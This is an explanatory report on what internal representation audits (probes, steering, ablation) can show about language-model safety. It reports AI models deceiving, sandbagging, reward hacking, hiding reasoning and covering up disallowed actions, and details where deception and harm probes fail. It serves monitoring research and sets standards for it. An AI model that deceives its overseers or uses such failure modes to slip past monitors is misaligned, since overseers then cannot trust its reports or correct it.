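# Evidence Standards for Safety Claims from Internal Representation Audits of Language Models

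## What an internal representation audit measures and what it is used to claim

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time, computing millions of intermediate numbers between input and output. An internal representation audit, or representation audit for short, examines those numbers to learn about the model's safety. An auditor may want to know whether the model represents its own statement as false, or represents its current situation as a test. Some audits only read the numbers, while others alter them as the model runs and record the effect on the output.

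Most safety tests grade only the text a model writes in response to prompts. A representation audit is attractive mainly because it can detect information that a model computes but never writes down. The audit measures lists of numbers inside the model, but people want to use it to support claims about behavior, such as that the model is honest or that a monitor will catch it when it is not. These claims need evidence beyond the measurements, and how much depends on the claim.

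### Activations, layers and token positions

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update to every vector and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write one layer's step as

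hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ stands for the vectors after layer l. The attention term (Attn) moves information between token positions. The MLP term, short for multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position on its own, starting from h′ₗ, the vector after attention has made its addition. Because layers add to the vectors and do not overwrite them, something written at layer 5 can still be there for layer 20 to read.

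An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an explanation for general readers, compares activations to neural activity in the human brain because both carry information and are hard to decode. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers, when it reads a 100-token prompt. An auditor therefore has to pick a layer and a position, often the last token of the prompt or of the answer. In their 2024 work on how models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues searched over layers and the token positions after the user's instruction to find where their method worked best. Such a search is sensible, but if an auditor reports only the best result, the score may be good by luck because the auditor tried many combinations.

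### Why developers read activations

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which explains why its interpretability team has changed its approach. The team used to aim for a complete understanding of neural networks by decomposing them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

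One reason to audit internal representations is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to its thinking. Current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and cites a similar finding from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigations of these cases "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted".

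These are good reasons to want internal evidence, but they do not affect how reliable it is. If anything, the decline of written reasoning makes reliability harder to judge, because auditors lose one of the few things they could compare an internal reading with.

Anthropic used readings of internal activations in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, a natural language autoencoder built from two language models. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it in English. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, and the finished versions recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. This objective does not require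 the description to be true or even readable. The descriptions are readable because of how the researchers initialised and constrained the training. In the audit, the tool found cases in which Claude seemed to suspect a test without saying so, and the researchers then checked this finding by other means. A fluent description can lead readers to a stronger conclusion than a numerical score would, even though both are derived from the same kind of vector.

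Simpler tools are in daily use too. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system, ahead of a model-based reviewer, two stages of investigation and a human response. ("Layer" there means a stage of monitoring and has nothing to do with the layers of a network.)

### Directions and probes

Much of this work assumes that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, so that activations lie further along the direction when the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as true of some concepts, while other concepts seem to occupy curved surfaces. The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation of one group of examples from that of another.

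d = (mean of h over deceptive examples) − (mean of h over honest examples)

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two deceptive answers give (4, 5) and (6, 3), whose mean is (5, 4). Two honest answers give (1, 1) and (3, −1), whose mean is (2, 0). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by that length gives a direction of length one, d = (0.6, 0.8). The distance of an activation h along d is written h·d and is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The deceptive answers score 6.4 and 6.0 and the honest ones 1.4 and 1.0, so any cut-off between 1.4 and 6.0 separates the groups.

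A probe arrives at a direction by training. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns a weight vector w and a constant b from labelled activations and returns a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose training on the same four answers gives w = (1, 0.5) and b = −4. For (4, 5), the sum w·h + b is 2.5 and the score is 0.92. For (1, 1), the sum is −2.5 and the score is 0.08. The other two answers score 0.97 and 0.18, so the probe sorts all four correctly. The difference-in-means direction also sorted them correctly, but the two directions are about 27 degrees apart. We can't tell from the labelled examples which direction, if either, affects what the model computes next.

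### Steering and ablation

To find that out, an auditor has to interfere. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets how far the activation moves along d, and its sign sets which way. With d = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the honest activation (1, 1) becomes (1 + 3, 1 + 4) = (4, 5), which is the first deceptive activation. With α = −5, steering moves (4, 5) back to (1, 1). Steering requires no retraining. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers have used it to change how often models refuse, how helpful they are and how they write.

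Ablation removes a component or direction from the computation. To ablate a direction of length one, the auditor measures how far the activation lies along it and subtracts precisely that much:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

A third entry in each vector makes the effect easier to see. Let h = (4, 5, 2) be the deceptive activation and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then h·d = 6.4, the part to subtract is (3.84, 5.12, 0), and what remains is (0.16, −0.12, 2). The third entry is unchanged because d has no component there. For an honest activation, h = (1, 1, 2), h·d = 1.4, the part to subtract is (0.84, 1.12, 0), and what remains is again (0.16, −0.12, 2). Later layers therefore can't use this vector to distinguish the deceptive answer from the honest one. The difference may still be available to them at another token position, which is one reason an ablation with no effect is hard to interpret.

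### How to score a probe

For example, a probe might score five deceptive answers at 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40, and five honest answers at 0.70, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

The usual summary is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0. Five deceptive and five honest answers make 25 pairs. The deceptive answers at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 each score above all five honest answers, which makes 15 pairs in the right order. The deceptive answers at 0.65 and 0.40 each score above four honest answers and below the one at 0.70, which adds 8. The AUROC is 23/25 = 0.92.

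A monitor needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, because an ordering alone doesn't determine which cases to flag. The threshold affects the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe catches four of the five deceptive answers and flags one of the five honest ones, a false positive rate of 20 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the false positive rate to zero, but the probe then catches only three of the five deceptive answers. The AUROC is 0.92 in both cases because it averages over all possible thresholds.

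### An invented audit

The running example is the fictional audit below. Its figures are invented, but it resembles a common kind of small study.

The auditors take one model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They write 200 prompts about facts that the model states correctly when asked plainly, so that ignorance cannot explain a false answer. In 100 of the prompts, the model plays a role with a reason to mislead, such as a seller hiding a fault in a car, and it answers falsely. In the other 100, it has no such reason and answers truthfully. The auditors record the activation at the last token of each answer, at layer 16 of 32. They train a linear probe, which they call a deception probe, on half of the prompts and test it on the other half, 50 of each kind. Its AUROC is 0.98, meaning that it correctly ranks 2,450 of the 2,500 possible pairs of one false and one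 truthful answer.

Next they treat the probe's weight vector as a direction and subtract a multiple of it at layer 16 while the model answers. The model lies on all 50 of the deceptive test prompts without this steering and on 15 with it.

### Five claims

A reader of these results might draw any of five conclusions:

1. The information is present: the model's activations distinguish its lies from its honest answers.
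2. The model uses that information when it lies.
3. A monitor built on the probe will work in deployment.
4. Steering along the direction makes the model safer.
5. The model has no hidden deceptive tendency.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, offer a way to distinguish such claims. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has association on the lowest rung (does A occur with B?), intervention above it (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals at the top (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. The ladder is most useful for the first two claims on the list. The other three also involve questions that the ladder does not rank, such as how often lies occur and what else steering disturbs.

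The most modest of the five claims is that the information is present, and the AUROC of 0.98 comes close to establishing it. But it is unclear which information the probe detects. In the invented audit, every lie comes from a prompt with a motive to mislead, and every honest answer from a prompt without one. A probe that detected the motive, or merely the role-play, would score just as well as one that detected lying. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction for refusal, arguing that accurate prediction justifies saying that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. To address this problem, an audit needs enough data of enough kinds, including an out-of-distribution test on data from a source or of a kind not used to build the probe, starting with lies told without any role-play.

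Testing whether the model uses the information requires intervening on the model, because further probing can't settle it. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that shapes both the activation at layer 16 and the answer, in which case the probe reads a by-product. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the information a probe can read differs from the information the model uses in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They split its activations into separate features and ablated sets of equal size. Ablating features used by both the probe and the model's own computation flipped the output in up to 27 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for features used only by the probe and 1 percent for random features.

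The invented audit does include an intervention, and the drop from 50 lies to 15 is some evidence that the model uses the representation when it lies. But the audit has no matched control, which would be an intervention of equal size that lacks the content under test, such as a random direction of the same length. A large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt an answer, and a disrupted seller may fail to lie about the car only because its answer is incoherent. Barez and colleagues add that a steering vector can change several features at once, or produce the wanted behaviour through a mechanism that the unsteered model never uses. Tests of whether a model uses a representation therefore need matched controls. They also need ablation as well as steering, because adding a direction shows what it can do, but removing it shows whether ordinary lying depends on it.

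A probe can work as a monitor even if the model does not use the representation it reads. A probe that reads a by-product of lying could be an excellent detector for as long as the by-product keeps appearing, just as a smoke alarm is useful although smoke does not cause the fire. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which follows models through training, supports this distinction and describes it as "sensors before levers". Probes could read the representations it studied from training step 1,000 onward at every model size, but intervening on the directions that probes find changed behaviour only weakly, and late in training.

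A monitor needs to perform well on the traffic it will actually watch. Suppose that at the chosen threshold the invented probe catches 45 of the 50 test lies and flags 1 of the 50 honest answers, a false positive rate of 2 percent. Suppose also that the deployed model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. If those rates hold, the monitor catches 90 lies and flags 1,998 honest answers, so about 4 percent of the answers it flags are lies. The figure for the same probe on the test set was about 98 percent, because half of the answers there were lies.

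Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, makes a claim of this type in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). It claims that probes allow real-time, scalable monitoring for reward hacking, in which a model earns its score by cheating on the task. The company found a direction by difference-in-means on simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction encodes, researchers looked at the internet text that activates it most, which included a passage on computers designed to do well on speed tests and one on a program that hid information in order to cheat. This is decent evidence about the direction's meaning. Goodfire also reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss. But in the benchmarks where it measured reward hacking, three open models hacked in 50 to 96 percent of their attempts.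 When cheating is that common, the proportion of alarms that are false stays low, so a developer whose model cheats once in a thousand attempts would have to measure that proportion again. The monitoring claim therefore needs data that resemble deployment, a comparison of the monitor's alarms with what the model did, and replication across models and training runs, because developers replace their models every few months and a probe is fitted to the activations of one model.

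Whether steering makes the model safer depends on what else it changes. In the two-number example, moving an activation from (4, 5) to (1, 1) lowered its first entry by 3. If a later layer also uses that entry to detect dangerous requests, the intervention has changed refusals as well as lies. The auditors counted lies on 50 prompts but did not test whether the steered model still answers ordinary questions correctly, or whether it now complies with requests it used to decline. The claim that steering improves safety therefore requires testing for side effects, meaning unintended changes in capability or behaviour, against a limit fixed in advance. *Lagged Coupling* suggests that, if its account generalises, effective steering in large models will require either much larger edits, with the side effects these imply, or directions chosen for their causal effect rather than for how easily a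 probe can read them.

The invented audit provides almost no evidence that the model lacks a hidden deceptive tendency, because it found only one direction, at one layer, for one sort of lie. Barez and colleagues note that even for refusal, where the evidence for a direction is unusually good, the model may also produce the behaviour through other structures that nobody has identified. Similarly, a deception probe that detects nothing is equally consistent with a model that is not deceiving anyone and one that deceives by a route the probe does not cover. Their survey lists verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most needed, because behavioural tests can only confirm presence. But they also acknowledge that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and an incomplete explanation cannot rule out what lies outside it.

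The requirement that comes closest to supporting this last claim is agreement with behaviour. Auditors try hard to draw deception out of the model in situations where it would have something to gain, then check the internal readings against what it does. Even when everything agrees, the result covers only the situations the auditors tried. A developer could honestly report that no deception appeared in a stated set of tests, by stated methods, on a stated version of the model, but could not promise that none exists. The 200 prompts do not support even the narrower report, since the model lied in half of them.

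## Size and variety of the test data

The hypothetical audit tested its probe on 50 lies and 50 truthful answers, all from prompts that one team wrote to one plan. With so few answers, the true error rates could be far from the measured ones. More prompts of the same sort would reduce that uncertainty, but they would not show whether the probe detects lying itself or the role-play and motive that accompanied every lie.

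### What a small test leaves possible

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms on 60 harmless prompts. A monitor that flags 5 percent of harmless prompts still has a 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6 percent chance of flagging none of the 60, so the clean result hardly rules out a rate of that size. By convention, the upper limit is the rate p at which a clean result on n prompts would have only a 5 percent chance:

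(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. After zero failures in 60 prompts, the true failure rate could still be about 5 percent. After zero in 300, it could be about 1 percent, and after zero in 30,000, about 0.01 percent. The rule applies to both missed lies and false alarms.

If the test does produce some failures, an exact interval replaces the rule. It contains every true failure rate that would give at least a 2.5 percent chance of seeing this many failures or more, and at least a 2.5 percent chance of seeing this many or fewer. The invented probe flagged 1 of 50 honest answers, or 2 percent, which gives an exact interval of 0.05 to 10.6 percent. The earlier estimate that about 4 percent of alarms in deployment would be genuine assumed that the true rate was 2 percent. If 100 of 100,000 answers are lies and the probe catches 90 of them, the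 interval allows the genuine share to be anywhere from 0.8 to 64 percent. So the auditors can't yet tell a developer whether the monitor would be worth running.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that Messenger built at Google to find models whose safety training someone has removed or altered. For each of three safety concepts, the scanner runs 16 pairs of prompts, such as a request for help building an explosive device and a request for help building a birdhouse. It computes the difference-in-means direction and measures how many standard deviations separate the two groups along it. A model passes if the separation exceeds 3.5. To test the scanner, Messenger set the thresholds on 13 models and classified the remaining one, repeating this for each of the 14 models. The scanner classified 10 of them correctly,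 or 71 percent.

The exact confidence interval for 10 out of 14 runs from 42 to 92 percent. Seven of the 14 were ordinary instruction-tuned models, which should pass, so a rule that passed every model would have scored 50 percent, well inside the interval. The evidence is also a little weaker than it would be with 14 unrelated models, because five of them are versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

Messenger argues that two of the four errors were due to wrong labels. For instance, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 belongs to the category that should pass, but the scanner flagged it, and it complied with 95 percent of harmful requests. The argument is fair for Mistral, but correcting the labels after seeing the results gives a score of 12 out of 14 under a rule that was not fixed in advance. The other two errors are misses under any labelling, because two modified models passed the scan but complied with 97 and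 100 percent of harmful requests.

### Prompts from one template

These calculations assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. Researchers often write prompts by filling in a template, for example by changing the product in a story about a seller who hides a fault. If the probe responds to the wording of the story, it will tend to get all the prompts from one template right or all of them wrong. A standard correction is

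effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Suppose the 60 prompts came from six templates, ten from each. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth about 11 independent prompts, and zero failures leaves a failure rate of 24 percent possible. With ρ = 1, they are worth six, and the limit is 39 percent.

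Templates can also make the test data too similar to the training data. If an auditor divides the prompts at random, most templates end up on both sides, and a probe can score well by recognising them. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, that learned from lies about one subject, such as geography, and then scored an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about others, such as science. However, all the lies shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise it. The test varied the subject, which probably mattered little, but not the template, which was the feature most likely to make the score misleading. *Rift* leaves a test on other forms of deception to future work.

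### Choosing the best result

When an auditor searches for the best layer and token position on the test set, it is easy to estimate how much luck adds to the winning score. If a probe has no information at all, its AUROC on n₁ lies and n₀ honest answers varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀))

On a test set of 50 lies and 50 honest answers, a probe that cannot tell them apart has an average AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.058. A search over 32 layers and 10 token positions covers 320 settings, and the best of 320 independent draws is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. If every setting were useless, the best would therefore score about 0.67. With only 10 lies and 10 honest answers, it would score about 0.88, which a reader might mistake for a working probe. A real search inflates the score somewhat less because neighbouring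 layers hold similar activations.

The invented audit's 0.98 is too high to arise in this way. But if the auditors had picked layer 16 because it scored 0.98 on the test answers while most layers scored 0.93, much of that difference could be luck.

The problem occurs on real data with Google's scanner. The scanner uses the same 16 pairs to compute a direction and to measure the separation along it, then picks the layer with the largest separation. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it reported a separation of 8.37 standard deviations. Messenger checked this score with a bootstrap, recomputing the separation on 1,000 random samples of 16 pairs drawn from the original 16 with repeats allowed. The 95 percent interval was 3.64 to 7.95, entirely below the reported score. Messenger attributes this to fitting the direction to the particular pairs used, and recommends reporting the lower end of the interval.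 By that standard, only two of the seven instruction-tuned models would still pass.

The usual remedy is to keep three sets of data: one to train the probe, one to choose the layer, position and threshold, and one used only once, to test the final choice.

### When deception is rare

Deception may be far rarer in deployment than the one answer in 1,000 assumed so far for the invented audit. Suppose a monitor detects 95 percent of deceptive responses, has a false positive rate of 1 percent, and watches a model that deceives once in 10,000 responses. A million responses then contain 100 deceptive ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are genuine is

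95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94 percent

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be genuine. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would take roughly 31,500 honest responses with no false alarms. A study with a few hundred honest examples is far too small to show this, whatever its AUROC.

A monitor of this kind may still be useful if something more accurate examines the responses it flags. It reduces a million responses to about 10,000, among which deception is about ninety times more common. OpenAI's monitoring system works this way, with probes running before a model-based reviewer. But the evidence for such a system has to cover the whole sequence, including whether the reviewer makes mistakes on the same responses as the probe.

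### A collapse on unseen data

The random error discussed so far shrinks as the test grows, but adding more data of the same kind does not reduce errors caused by a lack of variety.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes meant to detect harmful requests. They used seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, on the activations at the last layer and last token of each prompt. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

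Every probe was more than 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the collections used to train them. On harmful prompts from collections they had not seen, accuracy ranged from 0 to 30.5 percent for HarmBench and from 0.4 to 43.4 percent for AdvBench, so some probes missed almost every harmful prompt.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first tried a much cruder detector, a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short word sequences (n-grams) and has no access to the model's activations. Its accuracy on the original collections ranged from 84 to 100 percent and exceeded 95 percent for most combinations. A detector could therefore pass the original test on vocabulary alone, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that a probe has found a representation of harm. This result doesn't prove that the probes rely on vocabulary too.

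They then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o paraphrased them into different sentence forms, the false alarms mostly disappeared. They also ran the probes on the safe part of XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The table gives the share of prompts flagged, across the models and training sets in each experiment.

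| Test prompts | Correct response | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, unseen harmful requests | flag | 0 to 30.5% |
| AdvBench, unseen harmful requests | flag | 0.4 to 43.4% |
| Dolly, unseen everyday instructions | pass | 4.8 to 20.8% |
| Harmful prompts with the harm edited out | pass | 63 to 92% |
| The same edited prompts, paraphrased | pass | 0 to 17.3% |
| XSTest, harmless questions with alarming words | pass | 40 to 80% |

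The results on edited prompts are the most convincing, because the edit removes the harm and changes almost nothing else. The recovery on paraphrases is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues paraphrased only harmless text. A probe that labelled as harmless anything worded unlike its training prompts would also do well on that test, and the failures on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that some of these probes do roughly that. Testing paraphrases of the original harmful prompts would have helped to show whether they do.

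The failure does not seem to come from the choice of layer or classifier. Probes at the first and middle layers did about as badly on AdvBench as those at the last, and both logistic regression and a small neural network did poorly on the edited prompts. The models themselves can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5 percent of the prompts in each collection.

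### How much is the threshold?

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a probe's accuracy on it is the share of prompts that score above the probe's threshold. Suppose a probe gives every harmful prompt in a new collection a score of 0.4 and every harmless one 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy on the harmful prompts is zero, but its AUROC is 1.0, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 would classify every prompt correctly. Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC on the unseen collections, so some of the collapse could be due to a poorly placed threshold.

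The results on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions that was also new to the probes, provide a partial check on whether only the threshold had shifted. If so, the probes should still flag a larger share of HarmBench than of Dolly. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, they flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. For Gemma-3-27b with ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful training set, the probe flagged 10.2 percent of the Dolly prompts and none from HarmBench. Those Dolly prompts therefore scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so any threshold low enough to flag a HarmBench prompt would also flag them.

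For this pair of collections, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.90 and could be far lower. Even at 0.90, the probe would be useless as a monitor, because any threshold low enough to catch a single HarmBench prompt also flags at least 10.2 percent of Dolly. In other combinations, a shifted threshold explains the collapse better. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, the Qwen2.5-14B probe flagged 16 percent of Dolly, 30.5 percent of HarmBench and 43.4 percent of AdvBench, so it kept some ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. The threshold therefore probably accounts for some of the collapse, but not for most of the worst cases. Studies of this kind should report AUROC on mixed sets, as well as detection and false positive rates at a threshold fixed beforehand.

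### Deception probes and new kinds of lie

Research on deception probes usually reports AUROC, and it began with an encouraging result. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear probe to tell whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had been instructed to pretend to be honest or to pretend to be deceptive. Each instruction was followed by the same simple factual statements, presented as the model's own responses. The training left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply use whether the finished statement was true.

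They then tested the probe on responses the model wrote itself in quite different situations, such as concealing insider trading or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. This out-of-distribution test is better evidence than a test on a held-out half of the training set would have been.

The detection rate at a fixed threshold was less robust. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across all responses, although the probe judges each response by its average score. With the threshold set on whole responses, detection on the role-play data at a 1 percent false positive rate fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. The correction does not change the AUROC.

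Later work has tested whether such probes transfer more widely, mostly on smaller models. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play lies in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it wrote a misleading report about the trade, and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes trained on examples from each of those settings reached between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception. The role-play probe had learned a direction that mixed this information with features of role-play.

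Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested the original pair of instructions on ten deception data sets with Gemma 2 9B. The mean AUROC was 0.689. Scores ranged from 0.984 on a set in which the model was explicitly instructed to convince someone of a falsehood to 0.374 on a set in which it was under pressure to misstate facts that it knew. They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5 percent. Adding two hundred more facts would therefore have enlarged the training set without adding much useful variety.

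*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. They did equally badly on a set that the paper calls expectation-inverted, where the user asks for false statements and a true one counts as the lie. The second failure may be due more to the label than to the probe, since it is debatable whether a true statement can be a lie in this sense. The failure on sycophancy is harder to dismiss, because sycophancy is a common way for a deployed model to say what it does not believe.

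Transfer can also be worse than chance. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B with examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. Most of the probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on a test set in which the model falsely denies knowing how to do something dangerous. A probe that scores 0.13 rates an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 87 percent of the time. Reversing its scores would make it a good detector for that set, but an auditor would need labelled examples of that kind of lie to know to reverse them.

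### Two faults in the data

Some detectors appear to work because the honest and deceptive examples differ in a way unrelated to honesty. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested sandbagging detectors on honest and deceptive texts from a mixture of models. The detectors caught 89 percent of cases (95 percent interval 82 to 94). When the researchers compared texts from the same model, detection fell to 2 percent (interval 0 to 8). The detectors had learned which model wrote the text, and could even separate one model's honest answers from another's.

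The original interval was fairly narrow, so a larger test of the same design would have confirmed the wrong conclusion. These detectors used numerical summaries of text, not the suspect model's activations, so the result isn't direct evidence about representation audits. But an activation probe could fail in the same way whenever the lies come from a model fine-tuned to deceive and the honest answers come from the original model.

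The labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked a set from the Liars' Bench benchmark in which a model gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it answers correctly in harmless contexts. An AI checker disputed the answer key for 34 percent of the samples marked as lies and 13 percent of those marked as honest. If every disputed label were wrong, even a perfect lie detector would score an AUROC of only about 0.77 on this set. The checker also makes mistakes, so the true ceiling is probably higher. Still, the disputed labels are a reason for caution about poor scores on such a set, including some that Moustafa and colleagues report for another model.

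### Does varied training data solve the problem?

Ying and colleagues, however, trained one probe on all of their domains together, including sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, and it performed about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain. A general direction therefore exists, but training a probe on a narrow set fails to find it. Yoo and Skapars also found evidence for this. They broke the activations down into principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most, and searched for a small group on which the role-play probe would transfer. With 8 to 15 components, it nearly matched probes trained on two of the three new settings. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 for misleading reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 for sandbagging.

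That search used labelled examples from the new setting, which an auditor facing an unknown kind of lie would not have. When Yoo and Skapars had a language model choose the components from descriptions, without those examples, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. This method achieved most of the search's gain for the reports and about a quarter of it for sandbagging.

The same limitation applies to the result from Ying and colleagues. Their combined probe was trained on examples from every domain on which it was tested. The result shows that one direction can detect several known kinds of lie, but not that it will detect a kind the auditors left out of the training data. Anthropic came closer to testing this, though it fine-tuned whole models as lie detectors instead of training probes. The researchers drew lies from open models in 12 settings, trained on half of the lie types and tested on the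 other half. The AUROC was 0.95 on familiar types and about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

More varied training data does not always improve even average performance. Moustafa and colleagues found that a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any of the four test sets. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe for 31 models, using more varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others, an inconsistency that is also relevant to replication.

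Natarajan and colleagues conclude instead that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. When they picked the best specialised probe for each data set after seeing the results, the mean AUROC was 0.797, against 0.689 for the original instructions. A single probe chosen on separate validation data reached 0.721, so about 70 percent of the apparent improvement depended on picking the winner afterwards. But the specialised probe that came first on a random half of a data set also came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. On artificial data where the type of deception was known in advance, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases.

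A probe for a known threat therefore seems achievable with suitable training data. The evidence for a general lie detector is much weaker, and weaker still for models that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behaviour and deny it, and kept only samples in which the model's written reasoning showed that its answer was a lie. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 on lies that came from prompts to 0.75 on these. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary answers, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely above chance. A better threshold would recover part of this loss, but the lower AUROC shows that the probe also became worse at ranking lies above honest answers.

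### A data set for the invented audit

The auditors can separate lying from its setting by writing prompts in which the model plays the same sellers but the car has no fault, so the role and motive remain but the answer is true. They also need lies without any role-play. The following data set would include both, in the sizes calculated above.

| Part | Size | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lies of six kinds: role-play, direct instruction, agreeing with a mistaken user, omission, sandbagging, denying a trained-in behaviour | 300, from 50 separately written scenarios per kind | Whether detection extends beyond one kind of lie |
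| Truthful answers in closely matching scenarios | 300 | Whether the probe detects lying or the situation around it |
| Honest answers that look suspicious: fiction, alarming words, honest mistakes | 300, 100 of each | False alarms caused by style, vocabulary or error |
| Ordinary traffic | 30,000 | The false positive rate in deployment |

Fifty scenarios of each kind is a compromise. If the probe catches 45 of 50, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 78 to 97 percent. That is narrow enough to show that the probe works, but too wide to distinguish a detection rate of 85 percent from one of 95 percent. Ordinary traffic is by far the largest part of the test data, but it is the easiest to collect and needs no labels in advance, because auditors can examine whatever the probe flags.

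The auditors should keep all variants of a scenario in the same set, whether training, validation or test. They should train on five kinds of lie and test on the sixth, repeat this with each kind held out, and report every result, including the worst. Where a kind of lie requires fine-tuning, the truthful answers must come from the same fine-tuned model. A second person should check a sample of the labels. The auditors should also run a classifier that counts words on the same test as the probe. If it does equally well, reading the activations gave no advantage.

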